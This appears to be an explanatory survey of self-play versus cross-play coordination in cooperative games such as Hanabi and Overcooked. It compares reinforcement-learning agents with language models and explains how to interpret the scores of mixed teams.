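# Cross-play between different language-model agents in cooperative games

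## Self-play, cross-play and the games that test them

A cooperative game gives all its players one shared score. Researchers use such games to test how well artificial agents, programs that choose moves from what they observe, work with a partner. The older agents are neural networks that learned a single game by reinforcement learning, playing it repeatedly while training made the moves that led to reward more likely. More recently, researchers have used the same games to test language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. With both kinds of agent, they mainly want to know whether one that cooperates well with its own copy also cooperates well with an unfamiliar partner.

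In *self-play*, copies of the same agent fill every seat. For a language model, that means the same model with the same prompt template. In *cross-play*, the seats go to agents that were built, trained or prompted separately. A high self-play score reflects both skill at the game and how well an agent fits with copies of itself, and only cross-play can separate the two.

The distinction between self-play and cross-play hardly matters in chess. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so when the opponent errs, the agent scores 7 instead of the 3 it expected. In the cooperative tree, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that requires a matching choice from its partner. The partner chooses differently, and both receive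 1, the worst result on the tree.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation between agents. Two to five players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

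On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or one rank and points out every card of that kind in another player's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card returns one. If a player plays a card that does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Each card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but some studies let it keep the points it had, so identical play can receive very different scores in two papers.

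Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose the green stack stands at 2 and Ana tells Ben that his second card is green. The hint itself gives Ben only the card's colour. If the two of them name a colour only when the card is playable, Ben plays it, the card turns out to be the green 3, and the team has used one token to gain one point. Another pair might name a colour to protect a card the team must not lose, in which case Ben should keep it. If the pairs are mixed, Ana may follow the protecting rule and tell Ben the colour of the green 5, while Ben follows the playing rule and plays it. Although neither player broke their own rule, the team loses a life and the only green 5 in the deck, so it can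 no longer score 25 points.

Each of these rules for giving or reading signals is a *convention*, meaning that it works only if both partners use it and that another rule could work equally well in its place. Some conventions are much easier to guess than others. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* that people often arrive at "hint at playable cards" without discussion, whereas a code in which an arbitrary colour marks an arbitrary position in the hand needs explicit agreement. Bard and colleagues attribute the first kind to *theory of mind*, which is reasoning about what another player knows, believes or intends. Even first-time human players signal playable cards, and their partners confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified.

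### Overcooked

In Overcooked, both players can see everything in the game. Carroll and colleagues built it as a simplified version of a video game, with two cooks sharing a kitchen laid out on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. Each game in their study lasted 400 time steps. The difficulty is in moving around each other and dividing the work.

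How much the cooks need each other depends on the kitchen's layout. The table describes the five standard layouts and gives average scores from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) for ten agents trained by reinforcement learning from different random starting values.

| Layout | What it asks of the two cooks | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoid collisions in a small shared space | 259 | 257 |
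| Asymmetric Advantages | Take the jobs that each side of the kitchen makes easy | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Circulate through a narrow ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Pass items over a counter, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Discover that handing onions across the counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

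*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Forced Coordination as a layout where one cook has the ingredients and dishes and the other has the pot and the serving area. A good score is therefore direct evidence that the two worked together. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every step, so a fair score may only show that the partner kept out of the way. However, playing with an unfamiliar partner lowers scores most in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so being unable to work alone is clearly not the only cause of the loss. Gessler and colleagues trace much of it to unfamiliar positions on the grid rather than to clashing conventions.

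### How training produces private conventions

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a much smaller game to show where arbitrary conventions come from. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

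An agent that learns this game in self-play starts with small random preferences, which might lean slightly towards the fourth lever. Its two copies then match on that lever a little more often than on the others. These matches bring reward, and training strengthens the preference until both copies pull the fourth lever every time, for a perfect score of 1. A second training run might start from different random values and reach the same score on the seventh lever. When agents from the two runs play together, they pull different levers and score zero in every game.

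Two strangers can do better by reasoning about the payments. The nine best levers are indistinguishable, so choosing among them gives a one-in-nine chance of a match and an expected score of about 0.11. The tenth lever pays less but is unique, and two players who both see this collect 0.9 each time. Self-play training would never settle on that lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents reached 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained agents of the same kind.

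The lever game also separates zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner at the first meeting, with no earlier joint practice or private agreement. In Hu and colleagues' precise version of the problem, several designers may agree on a learning method, but not on names for the levers or any other labels, and each then trains an agent alone. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. Those teammates may be unprepared for strangers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the two problems have different solutions in the lever game. An agent that must join a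 population of self-play agents does best to pick at random among the nine 1-point levers, because its teammates pull those levers. If both players prepared for strangers, both should pull the tenth.

### The collapse in Hanabi

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, like the nine equal levers. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck doesn't change the game, so the rules give no reason to prefer one colour code over another.

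To measure the damage, researchers usually train one method several times from different random starting values, or *seeds*, and let every resulting agent play every other. The scores fill a square table with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the cross-play score of agents A and B as the average over both seatings,

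XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A first, B second) + J(B first, A second)],

where J is the expected score. The average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells is the gap between self-play and cross-play.

Hu and colleagues did this with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game. They trained twelve agents, three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. For example, in the logs of one badly matched pair, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

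These two figures shaped what later work expected, but they are the extreme case. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card was playable. It scored 17.65 in cross-play, although it wasn't designed to play with unfamiliar partners. Another self-play agent, which they picked for its good cross-play record, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, compared with 23.99 with itself. A safer conclusion is that self-play scores are nearly useless for predicting cross-play scores. The four training methods in the study scored within 0.2 points of each other in self-play, but their cross-play averages ranged from 2.52 to 22.07.

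Some agents show no collapse. Canaan and colleagues trained five agents with an older method, Rainbow, and paired them in every combination. The agents scored between 17.79 and 19.19 with themselves and between 18.30 and 19.33 with each other. Bard and colleagues had already noticed that Rainbow agents resemble one another, and suspect this is because the agent remembers only the last move, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. Yet the same five agents did very poorly with simple rule-based programs. They had all learned much the same habits, which helped them only with partners who shared them.

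The usual procedure pairs agents trained by the same method, which are hardly strangers in the everyday sense. Wolski and colleagues tested part of this concern by varying details of the training code. They kept the eleven versions that played competently and compared pairs of agents from the same version with pairs from different versions. The average scores were 4.89 and 4.85 respectively, which is not a meaningful difference. However, the test covered only one game, Yokai, and every version used the same basic training method.

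### Training for strangers

That recipe was *Other-Play*, which Hu and colleagues proposed. In every training game, it shuffles interchangeable labels, such as Hanabi's colours, at random and separately for each player, so a strategy earns reward only if it still works when the players' labels differ. A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), by many of the same researchers, introduced a method that trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a random player had made them, so that a hint conveys only its literal content. Repeating the training with the new agent in the random player's place then adds inference back one level at a time.

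Ordinary self-play training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap the nine equal levers but leaves the tenth in place, so choosing the tenth scores best on average.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with the auxiliary task. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. In these games, unlike the cross-play ones, players kept their points when they ran out of lives.

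But shuffling colours removes only the conventions that depend on *which* colour a player names. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling does not remove this convention, and a partner who has not learned it would not understand the hint. Treutlein and colleagues proved more generally that Other-Play can have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other, and suggested that this may explain the 8 points that plain Other-Play still lost in cross-play.

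Off-belief learning closes most of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play. Its first level, which uses no conventions, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play; the fourth scored 24.10 and 23.76. A harder test pairs agents with a *human proxy*, a program trained to imitate human players. SAD scored 0.83 in this test, Other-Play 8.55 and fourth-level off-belief learning 16.76. So an agent that scores almost as well in cross-play as in self-play can still score much lower with a different kind of partner.

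### Why language models might differ

The account so far applies to agents trained in the game itself. A general-purpose language model normally has not played millions of rounds of Hanabi with a copy of itself, so it has had no opportunity to develop a private code for yellow.

It also sees labels, which the strict version of zero-shot coordination forbids. Both Hu and Treutlein contrast their problem with the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York. People can often answer it because some places stand out to everyone, even though the payoffs don't distinguish them. Different language models learned from heavily overlapping text, so they may well find the same lever name or reading of a hint natural. Where a game allows conversation, they can also agree on what to do by talking. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) treats this as a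 new form of ad hoc teamwork, in which models adapt to each other in ordinary language without shared training or an agreed protocol.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that text helps agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers rewrote Hanabi's observations and moves as sentences and trained an agent on them in self-play. It cooperated with unfamiliar agents of quite different designs, including some that cannot cooperate with one another. The agent also had a new network, so its success cannot be attributed to the text alone.

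Language models may still do poorly in cross-play. Training on overlapping text could make them resemble the five Rainbow agents, which play well with each other because they share habits but badly with partners that don't. A model that hasn't been trained on a game may also just play it badly, so a low score with an unfamiliar partner may have nothing to do with conventions.

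## How to read the score of a mixed pair

Suppose two different language models play Hanabi together and average 11 points out of 25. That score is hard to interpret without the scores each model gets when it plays with a copy of itself.

### The pairing matrix

Researchers put these scores in a *pairing matrix*, a square table with self-play scores on its diagonal. Each row is the model in the first role, and each column is the model in the second. An average over the whole table is useful when comparing many training runs of one method, but studies of language models usually compare a few named models, so the individual cells matter more.

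Every mixed pair fills two cells, because either model can take the first role. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) average the two scores and write the result for models i and j as J(i, j). Wolski and colleagues also average over the two roles for trained agents. For models that write programs, Hayler and colleagues also average each model's scores over all its partners to get one cross-play figure per model. A model that fits one partner perfectly and fails with another can therefore get the same figure as a model that does moderately well with both.

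### An invented example

Suppose model A scores 18 with itself and model B scores 10 with itself. The average of the two, 14, is the *midpoint*, a natural first guess for the mixed pair's score. Now suppose the mixed pair's role-averaged score is 14, 11 or 8.

We would expect a score of 14 if each model contributed its usual share. A pair that scores 8 does worse than two copies of the weaker model, which suggests a problem beyond B's weakness. A score of 11 is easier to misread because it lies between the self-play scores of 10 and 18 but is still 3 points below their midpoint, and misunderstood hints could account for all 3. In this example, a pair can lose up to 4 points and still score between the two self-play results, and that margin grows with the gap between the models. This matters for *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which pairs two models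 with a substantial gap in self-play, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, and describes their mixed score as interpolating between the two.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the midpoint in a similarity score for trained agents. It adds the scores from both seatings of a mixed pair and divides by the sum of the two self-play scores, which is the same as dividing J(i, j) by the midpoint. The three invented results would get 1, 0.79 and 0.57. The researchers cap the ratio at 1 because cross-play sometimes beats self-play, and they set it to 1 when all the scores are zero because both agents have failed in the same way. This suits their purpose of grouping similar agents, but as a measure of cooperation, the ratio would rate two useless agents as perfect partners. It also doesn't work in games where scores can be negative.

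### Why the midpoint is an assumption

If the joint score is the sum of what the two players contribute separately, the mixed pair's average score over both seatings always equals the midpoint of the two self-play scores. Say A adds 12 points in the first role and 6 in the second, while B adds 3 and 7. Their self-play scores are 18 and 10, as before. The mixed pair scores 12 + 7 = 19 with A in the first role and 3 + 6 = 9 with B in the first role, so its average is 14, the midpoint. But a researcher who tried only the second seating would see a score below both self-play scores and might wrongly blame clashing conventions.

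In many games, the players' contributions don't add up like this. Suppose a team earns a fixed number of points if neither player makes a fatal mistake, and zero otherwise. If A avoids such mistakes with probability p and B with probability q, independently of each other, the self-play scores are proportional to p² and q² and the mixed score to pq. The neutral expectation is then the geometric mean of the self-play scores, √(18 × 10), or about 13.4. That is close to the midpoint of 14, but the difference grows with the gap in skill. If B scored only 2 with itself, the midpoint would be 10 and the geometric mean 6, so the pair could score 4 points below the midpoint without any misunderstanding between the players.

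How closely Hanabi resembles this case depends partly on the scoring rule. Hayler and colleagues score a team zero if it runs out of lives, whereas Ramesh and colleagues let the team keep its points.

Other games combine the players' work differently. In an Overcooked kitchen where one cook must pass every ingredient to the other, the slower cook may limit how fast the pair works. In a kitchen where either cook can do every step, one good cook may be almost enough for a good score. The table applies four simplified rules to the invented models.

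| How the players' work combines | Expected mixed score without any mismatch | What a score of 11 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | 14 | 3 points too low |
| Both must avoid a fatal mistake | 13.4 | 2.4 points too low |
| The weaker player sets the pace | 10 | 1 point better than expected |
| The better player can do the whole job | 18 | 7 points too low |

Real games rarely follow one of these rules exactly, so a shortfall of two or three points is weak evidence of mismatched conventions, but a collapse in the score is much stronger evidence. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites agents trained by Bard and colleagues that scored 20 to 22 points in self-play but 0 to 5 when paired with one another. Even if the weaker partner alone had determined the score, those pairs should have scored about 20.

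### Teams of three to five

In a larger team, the yardstick depends on how many of the turns each model takes. If A fills k of the n seats and contributions add up, the neutral expectation is

(k/n) × A's self-play score + (1 − k/n) × B's self-play score.

Ramesh and colleagues put exactly one Grok 3 Mini player in each mixed team and filled the other one to four seats with o4-mini. With the invented scores of 18 and 10, the expected score for a team with a single A player would be 14 in a team of two, 12.7 in a team of three, 12 in a team of four and 11.6 in a team of five. A score of 11 is therefore 3 points below expectation for a pair but only 0.6 below for a team of five. The self-play scores have to come from teams of the same size as the mixed team, because Ramesh and colleagues found that the best models' scores tend to drop as players are added.

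Clashing conventions also have less chance to do harm in larger teams. In a pair, every hint passes between different models. In a team of one A player and four B players, there are 20 ways to choose who gives a hint and who receives it, and 12 of them involve two copies of B. If all players hint to each other equally often, only 40% of hints pass between different models. A good score for such a team is therefore weaker evidence of compatibility than a good score for a pair.

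Researchers used this one-among-many design before language models played Hanabi. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) placed one tested agent among copies of another, in teams of two to five. For each of 200 random seeds, the tested agent played two games with every kind of partner. The seed determined the tested agent's seat, so no agent gained from always going first.

### Four causes of a low score

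Sometimes a mixed pair scores low because one player is weak. Ramesh and colleagues saw models try to play a green 5 on a green stack that had only reached 2, reasoning that it would add three points. That move fails with any partner, so letting each model do the task alone is a good way to check for this kind of weakness. In *The Collaboration Gap*, two models each see half of a maze and have to agree on a route. The researchers also gave one model both halves to test whether it could solve the maze from divided information without a partner.

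Games such as Hanabi have no solo version, so researchers screen players in other ways. Wolski and colleagues used a minimum self-play score to select competent agents. Hu and colleagues reported a second cross-play average that excluded the worst agent. Screening by self-play is riskier with language models because two copies of a competent model may misunderstand each other.

Two competent players can score poorly together if their conventions differ. Average scores cannot show whether mismatched conventions or weak play caused a low result, but records of individual games often can. If a hint leads to a bad move, the researcher can check whether the move would have been sensible under another common reading of the hint. The models' written reasoning also helps when it shows which reading each player assumed.

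Models may also use incompatible formats. *The Collaboration Gap* describes two copies of the same model, grok-3, that wrote maze positions as pairs of numbers, one with the row first and the other with the column first. The confusion was not obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order. Coordinate order is also a convention, but it deserves separate treatment because one sentence of instruction can settle it, which is not possible for the meaning of every hint in Hanabi.

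Format errors can also occur between a model and the game software. Ramesh and colleagues report that some models gave invalid moves or answers in the wrong format. They recommend code that re-prompts the model until it gives a valid answer or, failing that, resumes the game from the last valid move. If a study instead counted such an answer as a lost turn, the score would be lower even though the models understood the game equally well.

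Lastly, the result may depend on which model takes which role. An average of 11 could come from scores of 11 in both role assignments, or from 16 in one and 6 in the other. In conversations, the opening message can shape the rest of the exchange, and *The Collaboration Gap* reports marked differences depending on which model speaks first. The role-averaged score is a fair summary of such a pair, but anyone deploying the two models needs the score for each role assignment.

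### What "identical copy" means

Two copies of a trained Hanabi agent usually share habits that they developed by playing together. Two *text agents*, which are language models that researchers ask for each move in turn, may choose different conventions even when they run the same model with the same prompt template. This is because they have different roles, see different information, and draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones.

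Suppose a signal has two equally good readings, and a model adopts the first with probability p, whether it is sending or receiving. Two independent copies of the model then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 0.7. Pairing the model with a different one that has the same p would also give 58%. The gap between self-play and cross-play would be zero, even though mismatched conventions cause misunderstandings in 42% of games.

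If the second model's probability is q instead, the mixed pair's rate of agreement falls short of the midpoint by (p − q)². This shortfall measures how much the two models' habits differ, but not how inconsistent each model is. Hayler and colleagues give an example of such inconsistency from a signalling game where a safe option guarantees 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when paired with itself. They still call this pairing self-play, partly because developers may train models to work well with instances of themselves.

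A *code agent* is a language model that writes a program in advance to play every role. In self-play, one program fills every seat, so the same code produces and interprets the signals. The same model might write a program with a different convention if asked again, so Hayler and colleagues score pairs of separately written programs as a separate measurement.

### Shared scaffolds

A language model also needs a *scaffold* to play a game, which consists of the prompt, memory and action-parsing code. Most studies give both partners the same scaffold. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it can also remove mismatches that would occur between players built by different people. For example, one prompt that Ramesh and colleagues tested contains general Hanabi strategy and lists what each card could still be, given the hints so far. When both models receive such a prompt, it determines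 some of the conventions they use.

Hayler and colleagues use simple, general-purpose prompts because they think independent developers are unlikely to share a scaffold. Even so, their players all receive the same description of the game and are told to aim for high cross-play scores. Giving each model its own scaffold would be more realistic, but a low score could then be due to either the prompts or the models.

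### How many games

Long games with language models are expensive to run, so many published averages come from only a few games. Ramesh and colleagues ran ten games per team size for most models. Hayler and colleagues report one matrix in which each cell averages five games. Grok 4.5 paired with itself scored 0 there, with a standard error of 4.18, in a game where a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

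Suppose scores in the invented example vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each of the three pairings plays ten games. The mixed pair's 3-point shortfall from the midpoint then has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so it could just about be due to chance. With 50 games per pairing, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. *The Collaboration Gap* used at least 50 conversations for each mixed pair.

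Error bars in different papers are not directly comparable. Ramesh and colleagues' main charts show standard deviations, which describe how much scores vary between individual games. Hayler and colleagues give standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the average score. For the same ten games, a standard deviation bar is about three times as long as a standard error bar.

Averages over a whole matrix are also hard to interpret because each agent appears in many cells. The cells are therefore not independent, and a few weak agents can lower the scores in a large part of the table. Wolski and colleagues point this out for trained agents and address it by using each seed in only one pairing per version of the code. A study with four or five language models has too few models to do the same. Playing more games between the same two models would make that pair's score more precise, but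 it wouldn't measure any other pair.

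## Full games of Hanabi between different models

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in full games of Hanabi, in teams of two to five players. Almost all the games were self-play, but in one experiment that mixed two models, the teams scored between the two models' self-play averages. The trained agent SAD, by contrast, scored far lower in cross-play than in self-play. To judge whether language models are safer partners, we need to know how well they play and what kinds of mistakes they make.

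### The Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft scaffolds

Each player is a separate text agent, and no central program coordinates the team. On its turn, a player reads a description of the game, rates each legal move from −1 to 1, and chooses one. Ramesh and colleagues wrote three scaffolds, named after Sherlock Holmes characters. The scaffolds differ mainly in how much they help a player work out what past hints imply.

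The Watson scaffold lists the remaining hint tokens and lives, the discard pile and the other players' cards. It also lists what each player has learned directly from hints, such as that Ben's first card is yellow. When the researchers left this second list out, players gave redundant hints, because a model that sees each turn afresh has no record of the hints its partners have already received. Once the deck runs out, the prompt marks the final round and names the last player to move, so that nobody gives a hint to someone who won't get another turn.

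The Sherlock scaffold adds information about what each card cannot be. Suppose Ben holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and Ana hints red. Under Watson, the players read that Ben's second card is red. Under Sherlock, they also read that his first card is not red, and the game software lists every colour and rank that each card could still have. The software uses only the hints, so players must work out for themselves what the discard pile rules out. Sherlock also includes general strategy advice, the starting mix of cards, and an instruction for the model to estimate probabilities for its cards before it moves.

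Mycroft removes the software's deductions. A player learns only what a hint directly states about its own cards, and the prompt no longer lists what its partners know. Instead, the player keeps a scratch pad. On each turn, it receives the game state, notes, move ratings and reasoning from its previous turn, then writes updated notes about every hand. It also has to track card positions, because the remaining cards shift whenever someone plays or discards one. The researchers first tried giving players the full record of their earlier turns, but after about 30 turns the records became too long for the models to read at once, and most models' games lasted more than 60 turns.

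At each team size, nearly every model played the same ten seeds, which fix the order of the deck, so none of these models was dealt easier cards than another. Each played 40 games with each scaffold.

### How well the models play with themselves

With Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Grok 3 Mini scored 18.0 in teams of three and 17.4 in teams of four, the best result at both sizes. In pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored half a point higher than Grok 3 Mini.

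| Players | Typical self-play score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best language models with Sherlock | About 15 to 18 |
| Experienced human players | About 18 to 23 |
| R3D2, a trained agent that reads the game as text | At least 20 in teams of two to four, about 18 in teams of five |
| Trained agents that also search ahead during play | Above 23 |

The human scores come from 80,699 games logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game hobbyists. The best language models score roughly in the lowest quarter of those games. Many of the human groups had probably played together before, so their scores don't measure how well strangers cooperate.

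The high-scoring models are all *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The stronger ones averaged more than 13 points even with Watson, while most of the other models stayed below 10. Among the reasoning models, Sherlock raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.9, but o4-mini by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all the non-reasoning models except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost 4.1 points. These models could generally follow a simple rule such as always playing the safe move, but often went wrong when prompted to calculate probabilities.

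The software's deductions didn't help on their own. In a separate test, Grok 3 Mini played the same five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. With Watson it averaged 12.2 points, or 13.2 excluding one game that it lost early with 3 points. It averaged 14.5 with a prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark of strategic games. That prompt also includes such deductions, and removing them raised the average to 15.4. The full Sherlock prompt, which includes the deductions and tells the model to use them, averaged 16.1.

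Differences between studies can be even larger. SPIN-Bench reported 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, whereas Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. They note that SPIN-Bench didn't report how many games it ran or which seeds it used. This gap of about 8 points is far larger than any effect in the mixed-team experiment, so a mixed score is only comparable with self-play scores from the same study and scaffold.

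Average scores fell from Sherlock to Mycroft by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok 3 Mini, and about 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Mycroft and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Ramesh and colleagues chose these two models for the cross-play test because of that gap.

### One Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players

Each mixed team had one Grok 3 Mini player and one to four o4-mini players, all using Mycroft. The researchers compared these teams with all-Grok 3 Mini and all-o4-mini teams, and described the mixed teams' scores as falling between those of the single-model teams.

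As the invented example with models A and B showed, such a result doesn't rule out misunderstandings. A stricter test is whether the score rises in proportion to the stronger model's share of the seats, which averages 0.32 over the four team sizes. The last column of the table gives the score we would expect if the players' contributions simply added up.

| Team size | All o4-mini | All Grok 3 Mini | Grok 3 Mini's share of seats | Expected mixed score |
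|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1/2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 1/3 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 1/4 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 1/5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 11.3 | 14.9 | 0.32 | 12.5 |

By this estimate, replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini should add about 1.2 points on average. The researchers report a gain of about 1.7, but are inconsistent about which teams it covers. In the paper's conclusion, they report it for teams where the stronger model took one-fifth of the turns, which means teams of five. In *LLMs as Strategic Hanabi Agents*, the slides for their conference talk, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues call it an average gain.

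If 1.7 is the average over all team sizes, the mixed teams scored about 13.0, half a point more than expected. If it refers only to teams of five, they scored about 12.6, a full point more than expected. Neither reading shows any loss from mixing the models, so the interpolation claim passes the stricter test. The stronger player may have helped slightly more than in proportion to its share of the seats. That would make sense in Hanabi, where one player's good hints help several partners and saving a life benefits the whole team.

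The half-point surplus could also be due to chance. If we again assume that scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the mixed teams also played ten games at each size, the surplus has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the gain of 1.7 points refers only to teams of five, its margin is about 3.5 points, so the experiment would be little evidence that the stronger player helped at all. Using the same decks for every team should reduce these margins somewhat.

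Even with that much noise, the result rules out a collapse like SAD's. On the more favourable reading, an average loss of much more than one point is also unlikely. But any misunderstanding between the two models would affect the larger teams less, because many of their hints pass between copies of o4-mini.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ramesh and colleagues wrote that cross-play scores "reliably" fall between those of the weaker and stronger models. In the later version, they call the result "preliminary evidence". They tested only one pair of models, with one shared scaffold. They also write that successively adding stronger players improves a team, but no mixed team had more than one Grok 3 Mini player. The experiment can therefore show that the mixed score lies in between, but not how scores change as a team gains a second or third strong player.

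### Why mixing may have cost so little

Both models lose many points for reasons unrelated to their partner's conventions. To measure how well the models kept track of the game, Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare the players' Mycroft notes with the software's correct deductions in five-player games on five decks. On a scale where 1 is best, Grok 3 Mini's notes were rated 0.46 overall and o4-mini's 0.25. Both models did worst at carrying information over from earlier turns, where Grok 3 Mini was rated 0.39 and o4-mini 0.20. Because o4-mini judged its own notes as well as Grok 3 Mini's, the exact ratings may be unreliable, but their order matches that of the two models' game scores.

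Such errors can make a player act on a hint incorrectly. Suppose Ana tells Ben that his third card is green, and they have agreed that a colour hint means "play this card". Ben plays his first card before acting on the hint, so the green card moves into second place. If his notes still have it in third place, he plays the wrong card on his next turn. The team loses a life whether Ana is a copy of Ben or a different model, so this mistake lowers both self-play and cross-play scores. Replacing one of the players with a model that keeps better notes then raises the team's score.

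Poor tracking can also hide a real mismatch, because a misunderstanding affects the score only when the receiver remembers the hint and acts on it. If Ben has forgotten which card Ana pointed out, it hardly matters that he would have misread her intention.

The models also have fewer points to lose in cross-play because their self-play scores are low. Under Mycroft, pairs of Grok 3 Mini scored 14.2 and pairs of o4-mini scored 10.8. The first level of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, scored 20.92 in two-player self-play, so two players can score much higher than either pair by taking hints literally. The models may still use some conventions, such as hinting at playable cards, but their scores don't depend on a private code as SAD's did.

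The differences in play that the researchers describe are mostly stylistic. With the same Sherlock prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until the team had lost two lives and then became cautious, whereas Grok 3 Mini avoided losing lives throughout. With the Watson prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the hint tokens had run out, but with Sherlock it discarded more often. Such differences need not stop models from understanding each other's hints. A misunderstanding would arise if one model treated a hint as "play this" and the other treated it as "keep this", but the published averages don't show whether this happened in the mixed teams.

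A harder test would pair two of the best models and have the software track the cards, so that poor notes caused fewer errors. Sherlock tracks the cards, but its strategy advice could also steer both models towards the same conventions. The cleanest version would keep Sherlock's deductions and leave out the advice.

Further training might also affect how well a model plays with different models. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, using ratings of the possible moves as the reward. Its score with Sherlock rose from 4.8 to 12.3. A private code usually develops when a model practises with its own copies. Qwen3-4B learned from another model's judgments instead, so it may have avoided developing one, but it may have picked up o3's habits. The reported Hanabi scores come from self-play, so they can't show whether the training helps it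 play with different models.

### GPT-4-turbo with trained partners

An earlier study, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), supports the same optimistic view with a different kind of partner. It paired OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo with agents trained by off-belief learning at the first and fourth levels, called OBL-1 and OBL-4. For comparison, it also paired SAD with each of these agents.

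Their scaffold gave GPT-4-turbo the rules and some conventions of the game, the current situation and a list of its own earlier moves. Before choosing a move, the model wrote down how it interpreted its partner's actions. It then had to check that the move would not be a fatal mistake. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.33 points in self-play with both steps, 10.33 without the interpretation step and 4.33 without either. Without the check, the team lost all three lives in every game.

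In the table below, the midpoints use Hu and colleagues' self-play scores for the two levels, 20.92 and 24.10.

| Pairing | Score | Midpoint of the two self-play scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with itself | 13.66 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo with OBL-1 | 15.00 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo with OBL-4 | 12.00 | 18.9 |
| SAD with itself | 23.66 | – |
| SAD with OBL-1 | 11.33 | 22.3 |
| SAD with OBL-4 | 8.00 | 23.9 |

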